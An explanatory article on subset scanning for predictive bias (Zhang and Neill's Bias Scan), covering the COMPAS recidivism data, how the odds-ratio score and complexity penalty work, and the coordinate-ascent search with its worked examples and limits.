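# Subset scanning for predictive bias: how it finds over- and underestimated subgroups, and what greedy search misses

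## Predictive bias and the problem of too many subgroups

Subset scanning for predictive bias is a statistical method for checking an existing classifier. It compares the risk the classifier predicted for each person with what then happened, and finds the group whose outcomes depart most from their predictions. Any combination of recorded characteristics can define that group, such as women under 25 with no earlier offences, and the user does not have to name it in advance. Zhang and Neill (2017) described the method, which they call Bias Scan and first released in 2016, in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*.

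A probabilistic classifier estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome for each case, such as whether a borrower will fall behind on a loan or whether police will arrest a defendant again within two years. A single prediction is hard to fault, because if the model gives a defendant a 40% risk and police do arrest him again, 40% may still have been the best available estimate. Errors show up only across groups of predictions. If 400 defendants each receive a 40% risk and police arrest about 160 of them again, the model is calibrated for that group, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the rate at which the outcome occurs.

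Calibration for the whole 400 leaves room for large errors inside the group. Suppose the same people divide evenly by sex and age, as in this invented example:

| Group | People | Predicted risk | New arrests | Observed odds ÷ predicted odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 100 | 40% | 50 | 1.50 |
| Younger women | 100 | 40% | 30 | 0.64 |
| Older men | 100 | 40% | 30 | 0.64 |
| Older women | 100 | 40% | 50 | 1.50 |

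The total is still 160 arrests. But the model predicts too little risk for younger men (underestimation) and too much for younger women (overestimation). Predictive bias is a systematic gap like this between the predictions for a subgroup and how often the outcome occurs in it. Zhang and Neill measure it in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A risk of 40% corresponds to odds of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Half of the younger men had a new arrest, which is odds of 1, so their predicted odds would have to be multiplied by 1.5 to match the outcomes. This factor is above 1 when the model underestimates risk and below 1 when it overestimates it.

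### Bias within a group and fairness between groups

Predictive bias is a mismatch between the predictions for a group and that group's outcomes. Zhang and Neill distinguish it from predictive fairness, which concerns how the predictions for two or more groups compare, usually groups chosen in advance by race or sex. A model can have either problem without the other. If it overestimates the odds for men and women by the same factor, it treats the sexes alike but has predictive bias for both. A model with exactly the right probabilities has no predictive bias, but if arrest rates differ between two groups, then among people who are not arrested, it will usually flag a larger share of those in the group with the higher rate.

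The term "predictive bias" predates Bias Scan, and its earlier meaning is slightly different. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains that in educational and psychological testing, an instrument is free from predictive bias if people with the same score have the same likelihood of the outcome, whatever their group. This definition compares groups with each other, so an instrument could meet it and still be wrong about everyone. The two meanings coincide once each score is converted to the outcome rate among all the people who received it.

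Researchers make this translation in the COMPAS data set, on which much of the work on Bias Scan relies. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant) that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, partly on the basis of a questionnaire. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials use them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its journalists matched the scores from 2013 and 2014 to public criminal records by name and date of birth. The version that Zhang and Neill scanned covers 6,172 defendants, 4,997 men and 1,175 women. It records each person's sex, race, age, number of prior offences, type of charge (felony or misdemeanor) and COMPAS score. It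 also records whether each person was arrested again within two years, and 2,809 were.

Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, convert each score into a probability by replacing it with the proportion of defendants with that score who reoffended. The predictions are therefore calibrated over the whole data set, so any remaining bias lies in subgroups. Boxer and colleagues also warn that the outcome measures arrests rather than crimes. Police arrest some kinds of people more often than others, and "reoffending" in these data reflects that difference.

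The data became famous through a dispute about race. ProPublica reported that, among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants but only 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. It also reported that, among defendants who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe and other critics answered that the ratings meant nearly the same thing for both races. ProPublica's own tables support this, since 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants rated medium or high risk went on to reoffend. Chouldechova showed that these findings are compatible, because when two groups reoffend at different rates (51% and 39% here), a tool whose high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups cannot also have equal error rates.

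### What a check of single attributes can miss

Both sides of that dispute divided the defendants by race alone. Race is an attribute, meaning a recorded categorical feature, and "black" is one of its values. A subgroup defined by a single attribute is called a marginal subgroup, and most audits check only these. Such audits can find real problems. ProPublica also found that women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended at an estimated rate of 47.5% over two years, compared with 61.2% for men with the same rating, so the label overstated women's risk relative to men's.

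In the invented example, however, the bias does not appear in marginal subgroups, which are defined by sex or age alone. Men had 50 + 30 = 80 new arrests among 200 people, or 40%. The rate was also 40% for women, for the younger half and for the older half, and the model predicted 40% for each of these groups. An auditor who checked sex and then age would report that the model is calibrated, although its predictions are ten percentage points off for every intersection of sex and age.

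Such exact cancellation is contrived, and dilution is probably more common. If only the younger women in the table departed from the prediction, with 30 new arrests against 40 in each of the other three groups, women as a whole would show 70 arrests among 200 people, a rate of 35%, and so would the young as a whole. Averaging would halve the gap. If the affected group were one of twenty equal groups of women, the gap among women would shrink to half a percentage point. Boxer and colleagues note that a check for bias against black people in aggregate may fail to detect a bias that affects only black women. An auditor who already suspects a bias against that group can test for it directly, but the difficulty is finding biases against groups that nobody thought to suspect.

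### How many subgroups there are

The obvious remedy is to check every subgroup, which first requires defining what counts as one. Zhang and Neill form a subgroup by choosing one or more values of each attribute and taking everyone who matches on all attributes. An example is women under 25 with either no priors or one to five, on any charge. Choosing every value of an attribute, as this example does for charge, means ignoring that attribute.

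Subgroups of this kind are rectangular. In a table with one attribute as its rows and another as its columns, the cells where the chosen rows and columns meet form a solid rectangle once those rows and columns are placed next to each other. The younger men and older women of the example do not form a rectangular subgroup, because any choice that includes both groups has to include both sexes and both ages, and therefore everybody. The restriction gives Zhang and Neill a result that a person can read, instead of an arbitrary list of records from a data set.

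Counting rectangular subgroups is simple. An attribute with *k* values (its arity) has 2 to the power *k* possible sets of values, one of which is empty. For *M* attributes with arities *k*₁ to *k*_M, the number of subgroups is

$$\prod_{m=1}^{M}\left(2^{k_m}-1\right)$$

Two attributes of two values each, as in the invented example, give 3 × 3 = 9 subgroups: everyone, the four halves and the four quarters. Four attributes of five values each, such as age band, income band, ethnicity and district, give 31⁴ = 923,521 subgroups. Only 120 of these are marginal, including merged ones such as "the two lowest income bands", so an auditor who checked every marginal subgroup would have looked at about one subgroup in 7,700.

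The COMPAS data have fewer possible subgroups, but still many. Two sexes, six racial categories, two age bands, two kinds of charge and three bands of prior offences give 11,907 rectangular subgroups. Zhang and Neill also let the scan select on the COMPAS score itself, and the score's ten values raise the count to about 12 million, nearly 2,000 subgroups for each defendant. Many of these contain the same people or nobody at all, since 6,172 defendants cannot fill every combination, but there is no way to identify them without checking the data.

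Scoring every subgroup is feasible when there are a million of them, but quickly becomes impractical as attributes are added. Each additional attribute with five values multiplies the count by 31, so ten such attributes give about 8 × 10¹⁴ subgroups. A computer scoring a million per second would need 26 years to score them all once, and the test for chance findings repeats the whole search on many simulated data sets. Bias Scan avoids enumeration by improving one attribute's set of values at a time, which is fast but does not guarantee finding the best subgroup overall.

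Even with unlimited computing power, an auditor would find gaps caused by chance. As Zhang and Neill remark, finding some predictive bias is trivial, since hardly any subgroup has an observed rate exactly equal to its predicted one. Suppose a classifier correctly predicts a 40% risk for a group of 100 people. About one time in twenty, luck alone will produce a gap of ten or more arrests in either direction, as large as the gaps in the table above. An auditor who tested all 923,521 subgroups of a perfect classifier, each at the usual 5% level, should expect about 46,000 false alarms. A large gap in the worst subgroup is therefore evidence of bias only if it exceeds the gap that an equally wide search would find if every prediction were right.

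Searching more subsets takes more computing time. It also raises the score a subset needs to stand out from chance, so more real but modest patterns go undetected. But a search that covers too few subsets misses any pattern outside them. Neill describes this trade-off in *Subset Scanning for Event and Pattern Detection*, an encyclopedia entry on this family of methods.

### From disease maps to classifier errors

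Epidemiologists had already met these difficulties when mapping disease. A cluster of leukaemia cases may have a local cause or may be due to chance, and anyone who looks at the map first and then draws a line around the densest part will always find something. Kulldorff and Nagarwalla, in *Spatial disease clusters* (1995), proposed a test for clusters of any size and location, and illustrated it with leukaemia data from upstate New York. Martin Kulldorff published a form of the spatial scan statistic two years later that draws a circle around each location and widens it to include one neighbour after another. For each circle, it compares the likelihood of the data if the disease is more frequent inside with the likelihood if there is no cluster. The highest-scoring circle counts as significant only if it scores higher than the best circles from randomised data. Each randomised data set goes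 through the same search as the real one, so the test accounts for the number of circles searched.

With *N* locations there are only about *N*² circles, few enough to try them all. But circles fit many real clusters poorly, and the method loses power when the affected area is long and thin or irregular. In *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection*, Neill (2012) searched over arbitrary subsets of locations instead. There are 2ᴺ such subsets, but he proved that for many common scores, ranking the locations and evaluating only *N* subsets is enough to find the highest-scoring one. For the 97 zip codes of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, this takes about 40 milliseconds, while trying every subset would take around 10²⁰ years.

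He wanted to solve the dilution problem in detecting disease outbreaks. A 20% rise in fever cases at three hospitals can be too small to notice at any one of them or in the city's total, and becomes clear only when the counts from those three are combined. In tests with simulated outbreaks, his searches, limited to locations near one another, detected the disease two days sooner than existing methods.

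An outbreak may affect one age group, one sex or people with one risky habit. *Fast Multidimensional Subset Scan for Outbreak Detection and Characterization* (Kumar and Neill) extended the search to these patient characteristics. *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection* (McFowland, Speakman and Neill, 2013) then extended subset scanning to categorical data in general, without requiring geographic data.

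The multidimensional search needed little change to work on classifiers. A disease scan compares observed cases with an expected number for each place, which analysts usually have to estimate from past records. A classifier already provides a predicted probability for each person, and the scan can compare these with the observed outcomes. Zhang and Neill used the search to find groups of defendants with more arrests than predicted, instead of neighbourhoods with more fever cases than forecast. They still needed a score suited to yes-or-no outcomes and a proof that the fast search works with it.

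## How a subgroup is scored

Zhang and Neill score a subgroup by comparing two explanations of its outcomes. One is that the classifier's predictions are right for everybody. The other is that they are right outside the subgroup S, while inside it the true odds equal the predicted odds multiplied by a constant *q*. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability for person *i*, the hypotheses are

$$H_0:\ \text{odds}_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\ \text{ for everyone}$$

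$$H_1(S,q):\ \text{odds}_i = q\,\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\ \text{ for everyone in } S,\quad \text{odds}_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\ \text{ for everyone else}$$

The score F(S) is high when the observed outcomes are much more probable under H₁ than under H₀.

The constant multiplies the odds because a multiplied probability can exceed 1. Multiplying a 70% risk by 1.5 would give 105%, but multiplying its odds by 1.5 raises them from 2.33 to 3.5, a risk of 78%. The same *q* shifts different predictions by different amounts. Halving the odds turns a 40% risk into 25%, a 5% risk into 2.6% and a 90% risk into 82%.

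### From the likelihood to the score

To compare the hypotheses, the odds under H₁ have to become probabilities again. Multiplying the odds of $p_i$ by *q* gives the adjusted probability

$$p_i' = \frac{q\,p_i}{1-p_i+q\,p_i}, \qquad 1-p_i' = \frac{1-p_i}{1-p_i+q\,p_i}$$

Let $y_i$ be 1 if the outcome occurred for person *i* and 0 if it did not. This outcome follows a Bernoulli distribution, so its likelihood (the probability of what happened) is $p_i$ when $y_i = 1$ and $1-p_i$ when $y_i = 0$. Zhang and Neill assume that people's outcomes are independent, so the likelihood of the whole data set is the product of these terms. Everyone outside S has the same probability under both hypotheses, so their terms cancel out of the ratio.

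Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, write out the remaining steps. For a person in S who had the outcome, the likelihood under H₁ divided by the likelihood under H₀ is

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_i} = \frac{q}{1-p_i+q\,p_i}$$

and for a person who did not have it,

$$\frac{1-p_i'}{1-p_i} = \frac{1}{1-p_i+q\,p_i}$$

The denominators are the same, and the outcome only adds a factor of *q*. Taking natural logarithms, each person contributes $y_i \log q - \log(1-p_i+q\,p_i)$. Adding these contributions over the subgroup and choosing the *q* that makes the total largest gives the score:

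$$F(S) = \max_q \left[\log q \sum_{i\in S} y_i \;-\; \sum_{i\in S}\log(1-p_i+q\,p_i)\right]$$

For any fixed *q*, the score is a sum over people, which the fast search relies on. It depends on the outcomes only through their total, so errors that offset each other within a subgroup leave its score unchanged.

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero, and multiplying by *q*, gives the condition for the best value:

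$$\sum_{i\in S} y_i = \sum_{i\in S} \frac{q\,p_i}{1-p_i+q\,p_i}$$

The left side is the number of people who had the outcome, and the right side is the sum of the adjusted predictions. The best *q* therefore makes the two equal. The right side always increases with *q*, so at most one value can do this.

As an example, take 100 people with a predicted risk of 40%, of whom 25 have the outcome. The predicted odds are 0.667 and the observed odds are 25/75, or 0.333, so *q* is 0.5. Then 1 − *p* + *qp* is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, and

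$$F = 25\log 0.5 - 100\log 0.8 = -17.33 + 22.31 \approx 4.99$$

The outcomes are about 146 times (*e* to the power 4.99) as probable if the true odds are half the predicted odds as they are if the predictions are right. This ratio is not the odds that the classifier is biased, because *q* was fitted to the same outcomes. The score still has to pass the significance test.

Dividing observed by predicted odds gives *q* only when everyone in the subgroup has the same prediction. Suppose instead that half of the 100 people had a predicted risk of 20% and the other half 60%. The average is still 40%, but the best *q* is now 0.44. This lowers the 20% predictions to 10% and the 60% predictions to 40%, for a total of 5 + 20 = 25 outcomes. The score rises to 5.89. With many different predictions, *q* has no simple formula, and the computer finds it numerically.

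### Scanning in one direction at a time

Zhang and Neill run separate scans for overestimation, where *q* can be at most 1, and underestimation, where it must be at least 1. They need this restriction for their proof that the fast search works. If the best *q* for a subgroup is outside the allowed range, the best allowed value is 1, and the score is zero. A group with 45 observed outcomes and 40 predicted scores zero in a scan for overestimation, however many people are in it.

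An auditor therefore has to scan twice, once for overestimated groups and once for underestimated ones. The Bias Scan function in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, has a setting for the direction and by default looks only for groups whose predictions are too high.

### What *q* measures

The score compares a subgroup only with its own predictions, so the scan can report a whole population as overestimated. Kulldorff's spatial scan statistic instead estimates one rate inside a region and another outside it. Speakman, Somanchi and colleagues (2016), in *Penalized Fast Subset Scanning*, point out that this makes it weak at detecting large outbreaks, because the two rates are nearly equal when most of the map is affected. Most fairness measures also compare groups with one another, which may be why *humancompatible.detect* (2025), a paper on a competing toolkit, says the scan in AIF360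 uses a "non-standard definition of bias".

Ravishankar and colleagues connect *q* to one possible cause of bias. Suppose the training data contain too many people with the outcome in one subgroup, so that the odds there are twice what they should be. This could happen if a developer trains a model on records from a county where police arrest that group more often, then uses it elsewhere. They prove that, with enough training data, a classifier capable of learning the true probabilities will learn the doubled odds instead. If an auditor then checks it against a large unbiased test set, the best *q* for that subgroup will be close to 0.5. In general, training data that inflate the odds by a factor of Δ produce a *q* of about 1/Δ. An auditor who finds such a *q* can't be as sure that biased training data caused it, since a poorly chosen model can produce the same *q* from sound data.

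### Large groups with small gaps

The score depends on how many people are in the subgroup as well as on *q*. The following invented groups all have a predicted risk of 40%:

| People | Observed rate | *q* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 0.50 | 4.99 |
| 2,000 | 36% | 0.84 | 6.75 |
| 100,000 | 39% | 0.96 | 20.9 |

The group of 2,000 outranks the group of 100, although its predictions are wrong by four percentage points instead of fifteen. A gap of one point is enough for the highest score if the group is large enough. When everyone has the same predicted risk *p* and the gap is small, the score is close to

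$$F \approx \frac{n \times (\text{observed rate} - p)^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

where *n* is the number of people. Doubling the number of people doubles the score, while doubling the gap multiplies it by four.

This is a sensible way to rank evidence because small groups often show large gaps by luck. If two people each have a 40% risk of arrest, there is a 36% chance that neither is arrested, which would put their observed rate 40 points below the prediction. A ranking by gap would put many such pairs at the top, but each pair's score is only about 1.

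The score is a poor way to rank severity. A judge who sees a risk of 40% would probably make the same decision at 36%, the actual rate in the group of 2,000, but might well make a different one at 25%, the actual rate in the group of 100. The error in the smaller group therefore matters more for the people concerned. An auditor might still defend the order in the table by counting outcomes, since the model predicted 80 too many in the larger group and only 15 too many in the smaller one.

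Zhang and Neill's results on the COMPAS data show how this can affect an audit. Their first scan for overestimation returned the 2,085 defendants with no prior offences. Their predicted risk averaged 38%, and 29% of them reoffended. Another scan returned a group of 169 women with misdemeanor charges, but only after Zhang and Neill had refitted the model to account for prior offences. The women's predicted risk averaged 37%, and 17% of them reoffended. The gap was 20 points for the women and 9 for the larger group, but the women's score was 17.0, while the formula gives roughly 37 for the larger group if each member had the average prediction. The gaps are not strictly comparable because the refitting changed the predictions between the scans, but an auditor who had stopped after the first scan would not have learned about these women.

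An auditor who cares about severity should therefore read the score together with the group's size, its predicted and observed rates, and *q*. A scan returns only the highest-scoring subgroup, so it also helps to correct the bias already found and scan again, as Zhang and Neill did. One method in HumanCompatible's competing toolkit, documented in *Bias Detection*, instead returns the largest gap in percentage points between any subgroup and everyone outside it. This gap is easier to interpret than the score, but it does not measure predictive bias.

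### Why the whole subgroup shares one factor

Giving each person a separate *q* would make the alternative hypothesis overfit the data. In a scan for overestimation, the best factor for anyone who did not have the outcome would be zero, which lowers their predicted risk to zero. The best factor for anyone who did have it would be 1, which leaves their prediction unchanged. Suppose 100 people each have a predicted risk of 40%, and 40 of them have the outcome. The predictions are perfectly calibrated for this group, but with separate factors the 60 people without the outcome would each add −log 0.6, or 0.51, to the score. The group would score 30.6, compared with zero under one shared factor.

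Giving each category its own factor would be less extreme but have the same weakness. Speakman and colleagues discuss this for disease surveillance, where the categories are locations. If each location had its own factor, any location with even slightly more cases than expected would raise the score, and the highest-scoring subset would include all of them. About half of all locations are above expectation in an ordinary week, so that subset would be mostly noise.

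All parts of a subgroup share one factor, *q*, so each must fit the same size of bias. When *q* is 0.5 and the predicted risk is 40%, a person without the outcome adds 0.22 to the score and a person with it subtracts 0.47. So adding another category of people with the same predicted risk raises the total at that *q* only if fewer than about 32% of them had the outcome. A category with a rate of 38% is left out, even though that rate is also slightly below the prediction. However, real biases may vary within a subgroup, and a single *q* then describes only their overall effect.

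### The complexity penalty

Even with a shared *q*, a scan can fit noise when it chooses which attribute values to include. The group of 169 women, for example, includes only those with no more than five prior offences, one of three racial categories, and a COMPAS score of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. There is no obvious reason why a bias would affect women who score 3 or 6 but not those who score 4 or 5. An attribute with ten values has 1,023 possible non-empty sets of values, and some of them will fit the data well by chance.

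The remedy is to charge for complexity. Boxer and colleagues, following Zhang and Neill, subtract a fixed amount *c* for each attribute value in the subgroup's definition:

$$F_{\text{pen}}(S) = F(S) - c \times (\text{number of values included})$$

An attribute with all its values included adds nothing to the count, because including every value is the same as ignoring the attribute. A subgroup defined only as "women" is therefore penalized for one value. Without this exemption, it would also be penalized for all ten COMPAS scores and every racial category.

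Another of Zhang and Neill's findings shows how the penalty changes the ranking. In their second round of scans, the highest-scoring underestimated group consisted of men aged 25 or under, from the five racial categories other than white, with one of seven COMPAS scores. They also report the scores after dropping one condition at a time. Applying the rule used by Boxer and colleagues, with *c* = 1, gives these results:

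| Subgroup | People | Score | Values included | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young men, five racial categories, seven COMPAS scores | 531 | 28.6 | 14 | 14.6 |
| Young men, any race, seven COMPAS scores | 739 | 26.4 | 9 | 17.4 |
| Young men, five racial categories, any COMPAS score | 821 | 24.0 | 7 | 17.0 |

Without a penalty, the most detailed definition scores highest. The condition on race adds only 2.2 to the score and uses five values, so with any penalty above 0.44 per value, the definition without it scores higher. No reasonable penalty would justify dropping the condition on age instead, because that would reduce the score to 5.0. An auditor can conclude that the problem mainly concerns young men and that race adds little to the description.

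The rule heavily penalizes attributes with many values. Leaving out one of the ten COMPAS scores adds a penalty for each of the other nine, so the exclusion has to raise F by more than 9*c*. Even so, a penalty does not guarantee a definition that makes sense. In the group of women, ignoring the COMPAS score would remove the penalty for five values but lower F by 8, from 17.0 to 9.0, so the odd list of scores would remain at any penalty below 1.6 per value.

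Boxer and colleagues used a penalty of 1 for COMPAS, so each additional value has to multiply the likelihood ratio of the alternative hypothesis to the null by at least 2.7. Speakman and colleagues' work on disease outbreaks offers another way to choose the penalty. They prove that if the bonus or penalty for each location equals the logarithm of its prior odds of being affected, the subset with the highest penalised score is the most probable one given the data. On this reading, a penalty of 1 means that each value has a 27% prior chance of belonging to the biased subgroup. No penalty means a 50% chance, which makes a scattered half of the COMPAS scores as plausible in advance as any single score. This interpretation is only a rough guide, because the exemption for complete attributes does not fit it.

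In practice, auditors choose the penalty by judgement. Users may need to tune it, according to the AIF360 documentation. The default is 10⁻¹⁷, which is effectively zero. An auditor can run the scan with several penalties and see how much each simplification of the subgroup lowers the score.

The comparison works only if the scores are sound. An AIF360 tutorial uses a penalty of 1 to scan synthetic data on 1.4 million people who saw an advertisement. The scan returns people who do not own a home, live in an urban or unknown area, and have a high or unknown income. The model predicted 1,907 clicks from this group, but the actual number was 281. For all non-homeowners, it predicted 1,944 clicks and the actual number was 332, so the other two conditions contribute almost nothing, and the tutorial drops them for simplicity.

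The penalty probably failed to remove the additional values because the tutorial uses yes-or-no predictions, although the data set also contains probabilities. A prediction of exactly 1 means that the person is certain to click under H₀, and the score then grows without limit as *q* approaches zero. Software has to set a small minimum for *q*, at which every surplus predicted click adds −log *q* to the score. The longer definition has a surplus of 1,626 clicks and the shorter one 1,612. With *q* close to zero, those 14 extra clicks add more to the score than the penalty of 4 for the additional values subtracts.

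## How the search works: exact for one attribute, approximate for several

Bias Scan searches for the highest-scoring subgroup without scoring every possible one. It works on one attribute at a time, choosing which of that attribute's values to include while the choices on every other attribute stay fixed. The values of a ten-value attribute can be included in 1,023 combinations, and the scan is guaranteed to find the best one after scoring at most 19 of them. Repeating this exact step for one attribute after another leads to a high-scoring subgroup, but not necessarily the highest-scoring one.

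### Ranking instead of trying every set

The shortcut comes from the way Neill ranked locations on disease maps. It works for any score with what he calls the linear-time subset scanning property, which means the items can be ranked so that the highest-scoring set is always the top *k* items, for some *k*. With four ranked items, the search only has to score the first, the first two, the first three and all four.

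For disease counts, the ranking uses the ratio of observed to expected cases. To prove that this ranking works, Neill supposes that the highest-scoring set has a gap, where it includes one location but leaves out another with a higher ratio. Removing the lower-ranked location or adding the higher-ranked one would narrow the gap. Some weighted average of the two resulting sets' totals has as many expected cases as the original set and at least as many observed ones, so it scores at least as high. Because the score is a convex function of these totals, the average cannot score higher than both new sets. At least one of the changes therefore keeps the score as high as before, and repeating the argument closes every gap.

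The top-ranked item may not score highest on its own. In one of Neill's examples, one location has 10 cases against 1 expected and another has 100 against 50. The first ranks higher because its ratio is higher, but it scores 14.0 alone, while the second scores 19.3. The ranking still finds the best subset, which contains both locations and scores 25.6.

### Yes-or-no outcomes and penalties

Ranking by observed over expected cases can fail for yes-or-no outcomes. Speakman and colleagues show this with a large town and two villages:

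| Place | People | Expected cases | Observed cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 4,000 | 300 | 1,500 | 5.0 |
| East village | 40 | 8 | 25 | 3.1 |
| West village | 40 | 4 | 12 | 3.0 |

(The place names are added here.) The best set is the town and the west village without the east village, but a search that follows the ranking would never test it. The town is so large that it pulls the common factor to almost 5. In this example the factor multiplies the rate itself, so it raises the east village's expected rate from 20% to nearly 100%, a very poor fit for a village where 15 of 40 people stayed well. In the west village, the same factor raises the expected rate from 10% to about 50%. The observed rate of 30% fits the raised rate better than the original one.

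Ranking stops working altogether when scores include penalties. Suppose each location in a set lowers the set's score by one point. Speakman and colleagues consider a small location with 5 cases where 2 were expected, and two large ones, each with 68 cases where 55 were expected. After the penalty, the small location scores 0.58 alone, each large one scores 0.43 alone, and the small one paired with a large one scores 0.06. The small location ranks first among single locations, but the highest-scoring set, at 0.86, is the two large locations without it, so no fixed ranking can be right.

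They solve both problems by holding *q* fixed for a moment. At a fixed *q*, the score is a sum over people, so it is also a sum over the values of an attribute. The value *v* contributes

$$\lambda_v(q) = Y_v \log q - \sum_{i \in v} \log(1 - p_i + q\,p_i)$$

where $Y_v$ is the number of people with that value who had the outcome. The best set at this *q* contains every value with a positive contribution and no others. This is the additive linear-time subset scanning property (ALTSS), and Zhang and Neill prove that their score has it.

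The best *q* is unknown at the start, but the scan needs to check only a few ranges of *q*. A value's contribution has the same form as the score of a whole subgroup, whose slope, as shown earlier, is zero at no more than one *q*. The contribution therefore changes sign at most twice. An attribute with *n* values has at most 2*n* of these sign changes, with at most 2*n* − 1 intervals between them. Within an interval no contribution changes sign, so one set of values is best throughout. The scan scores each interval's best set at that set's own best *q* and keeps the highest-scoring one. For four values, as Boxer and colleagues point out, this means scoring at most 7 of the 15 non-empty sets.

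The search can handle a penalty of *c* per value by subtracting *c* from every contribution. It can't handle the exemption for complete attributes this way, because whether one value is penalized depends on whether all the others are present. But the exemption affects only the set that contains every value, and a program can score that set separately.

Without a penalty, a scan in a single direction has to check even fewer sets, at most *n*, because all contributions are zero at *q* = 1 and the values therefore share one crossing point. Neill's ranking then works again if it orders the values by their other crossing point instead of by the ratio of observed to expected cases.

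### A worked example

Take an attribute with four values, districts A to D, and 100 people in each. The classifier predicts a 40% risk for everyone. An overestimation scan considers only values of *q* below 1:

| District | Outcomes | Score alone | Contribution at *q* = 0.5 | Range of *q* with a positive contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 9.15 | +8.45 | 0.11 to 1 |
| B | 30 | 2.16 | +1.52 | 0.40 to 1 |
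| C | 38 | 0.08 | −4.03 | 0.84 to 1 |
| D | 50 | 0 | −12.34 | none |

The crossing points leave three candidates. Between 0.11 and 0.40 the best set is A alone, between 0.40 and 0.84 it is A and B, and above 0.84 it is A, B and C. Since the predictions are all equal, sorting by outcome rate gives the same order, with all four districts as one more candidate that cannot win:

| Set | Observed rate | Best *q* | Score |
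|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0% | 0.38 | 9.15 |
| A, B | 25.0% | 0.50 | 9.97 |
| A, B, C | 29.3% | 0.62 | 7.40 |
| A, B, C, D | 34.5% | 0.79 | 2.57 |

Districts A and B together have the highest score. B alone scores only 2.16, which an auditor checking one district at a time would probably dismiss. Adding C, whose rate of 38% fits their common factor badly, would lower the score by more than two points.

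Weak signals can reinforce each other in this procedure. Adding B to A raises the score by 0.82. If C also had 30 outcomes, then adding C would raise the score by another 1.74, because adding B has already moved the common factor towards a value that fits C.

With a penalty of one point per district, A alone scores 8.15 and A with B scores 7.97, so the scan returns only A instead of A with B. Neither result is wrong, and an auditor who sees both learns that the evidence for including B is weak.

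If none of the people with a given value had the outcome, that value makes a positive contribution at every *q* below 1. An overestimation scan without a penalty will therefore always include the value, even if it describes a single person, which is one way odd categories get into results when data are sparse. With a penalty of one point, a *q* of 0.5 and predictions of 40%, the scan includes such a value only if it describes at least five people.

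### From one attribute to several

If subgroups did not have to be rectangular, an auditor could use the additive property to solve the whole problem at once by merging all the attributes into one. Its values would be complete combinations, such as "white woman under 25, felony charge, no priors, COMPAS score 4". The six attributes of the COMPAS data have 1,440 combinations, so the auditor would need to score at most 2,879 sets. But the result would be a long list of scattered combinations, chosen largely because their outcomes happened to be low.

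Rectangular subgroups do not allow this, because the choices on different attributes depend on each other. Whether women belong in the subgroup depends on which age bands it includes, and whether an age band belongs depends on which sexes it includes. Bias Scan therefore settles one attribute at a time and takes the rest as given, a procedure known as coordinate ascent. Ravishankar and colleagues set it out as a list of steps, which come to this:

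1. Choose a starting subgroup by picking a random non-empty set of values for each attribute.
2. Mark every attribute as unchecked.
3. Pick an unchecked attribute at random and release it, so that all its values are allowed. Keep the conditions on the other attributes.
4. Divide the people who now match by their value of the released attribute, and find the best set of values exactly.
5. If the new subgroup scores higher than the old one, adopt it and mark all attributes as unchecked. Otherwise keep the old one. In both cases, mark the released attribute as checked.
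6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until every attribute is checked.
7. Save the subgroup if it is the best so far, and restart from step 1.
8. After a fixed number of restarts, return the best subgroup and its score.

Published versions differ in small ways. Boxer and colleagues start the first climb from the whole population and later climbs from random subgroups. Zhang and Neill's original version repeatedly goes through all the attributes in random order and stops when a full round brings no improvement.

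The search finds the right subgroup in the diluted example from the first section, where only younger women, with a rate of 30%, depart from the predicted 40%. The whole population scores 0.52. If the scan optimizes over sex first, it keeps only women, and the score rises to 1.06. Optimizing over age then narrows the subgroup to younger women, who score 2.16. Checking sex again changes nothing, so the search stops. It succeeds here because sex and age each show some of the bias on their own.

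A random start can leave the search stuck when there are many attributes. If each value has an even chance of inclusion, each attribute roughly halves the starting subgroup, so with ten attributes only about one person in a thousand matches. In a small data set, the starting subgroup may be empty. If it stays empty no matter which single attribute's restriction is lifted, the climb ends with a score of zero.

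### What is guaranteed, and what "linear time" means

Every climb ends, because each accepted change raises the score and the number of subgroups is finite. At that point, no change to a single attribute's values can raise the score, however many values it adds or removes. A search that added or removed one value at a time would give a weaker guarantee. Changing two attributes together could still raise the score, so a climb can stop short of the best subgroup, as a later section explains.

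General theorems about greedy search don't provide a guarantee either. They show that greedy search comes close to the best set when the score has diminishing returns, meaning that each item adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. Neill shows that one of the standard scan scores for disease counts lacks this property. Bias Scan's score lacks it too, because in the example above the second district with 30 outcomes added more than the first.

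The case for the full procedure rests on restarts. Boxer and colleagues cite a result by McFowland, Somanchi and Neill from 2018, who used a similar search to find groups that respond unusually to a treatment. With repeated starts, that search reaches a nearly optimal subgroup with high probability. How many starts this takes depends on the data. If a random start leads to the best subgroup with a given probability, and the starts are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is easy to calculate:

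| Success rate of one start | 10 starts all miss | 150 starts all miss | 500 starts all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.05% | almost never |
| 1% | 90% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 86% | 61% |

An auditor does not know which row applies, but can run the scan several times with different random seeds. If the runs disagree, there were too few restarts. If they agree, the result is more credible, although they could all still miss a better subgroup that few starts lead to. This dependence on chance is presumably why *humancompatible.detect* calls the scan in AIF360 a "probabilistic method".

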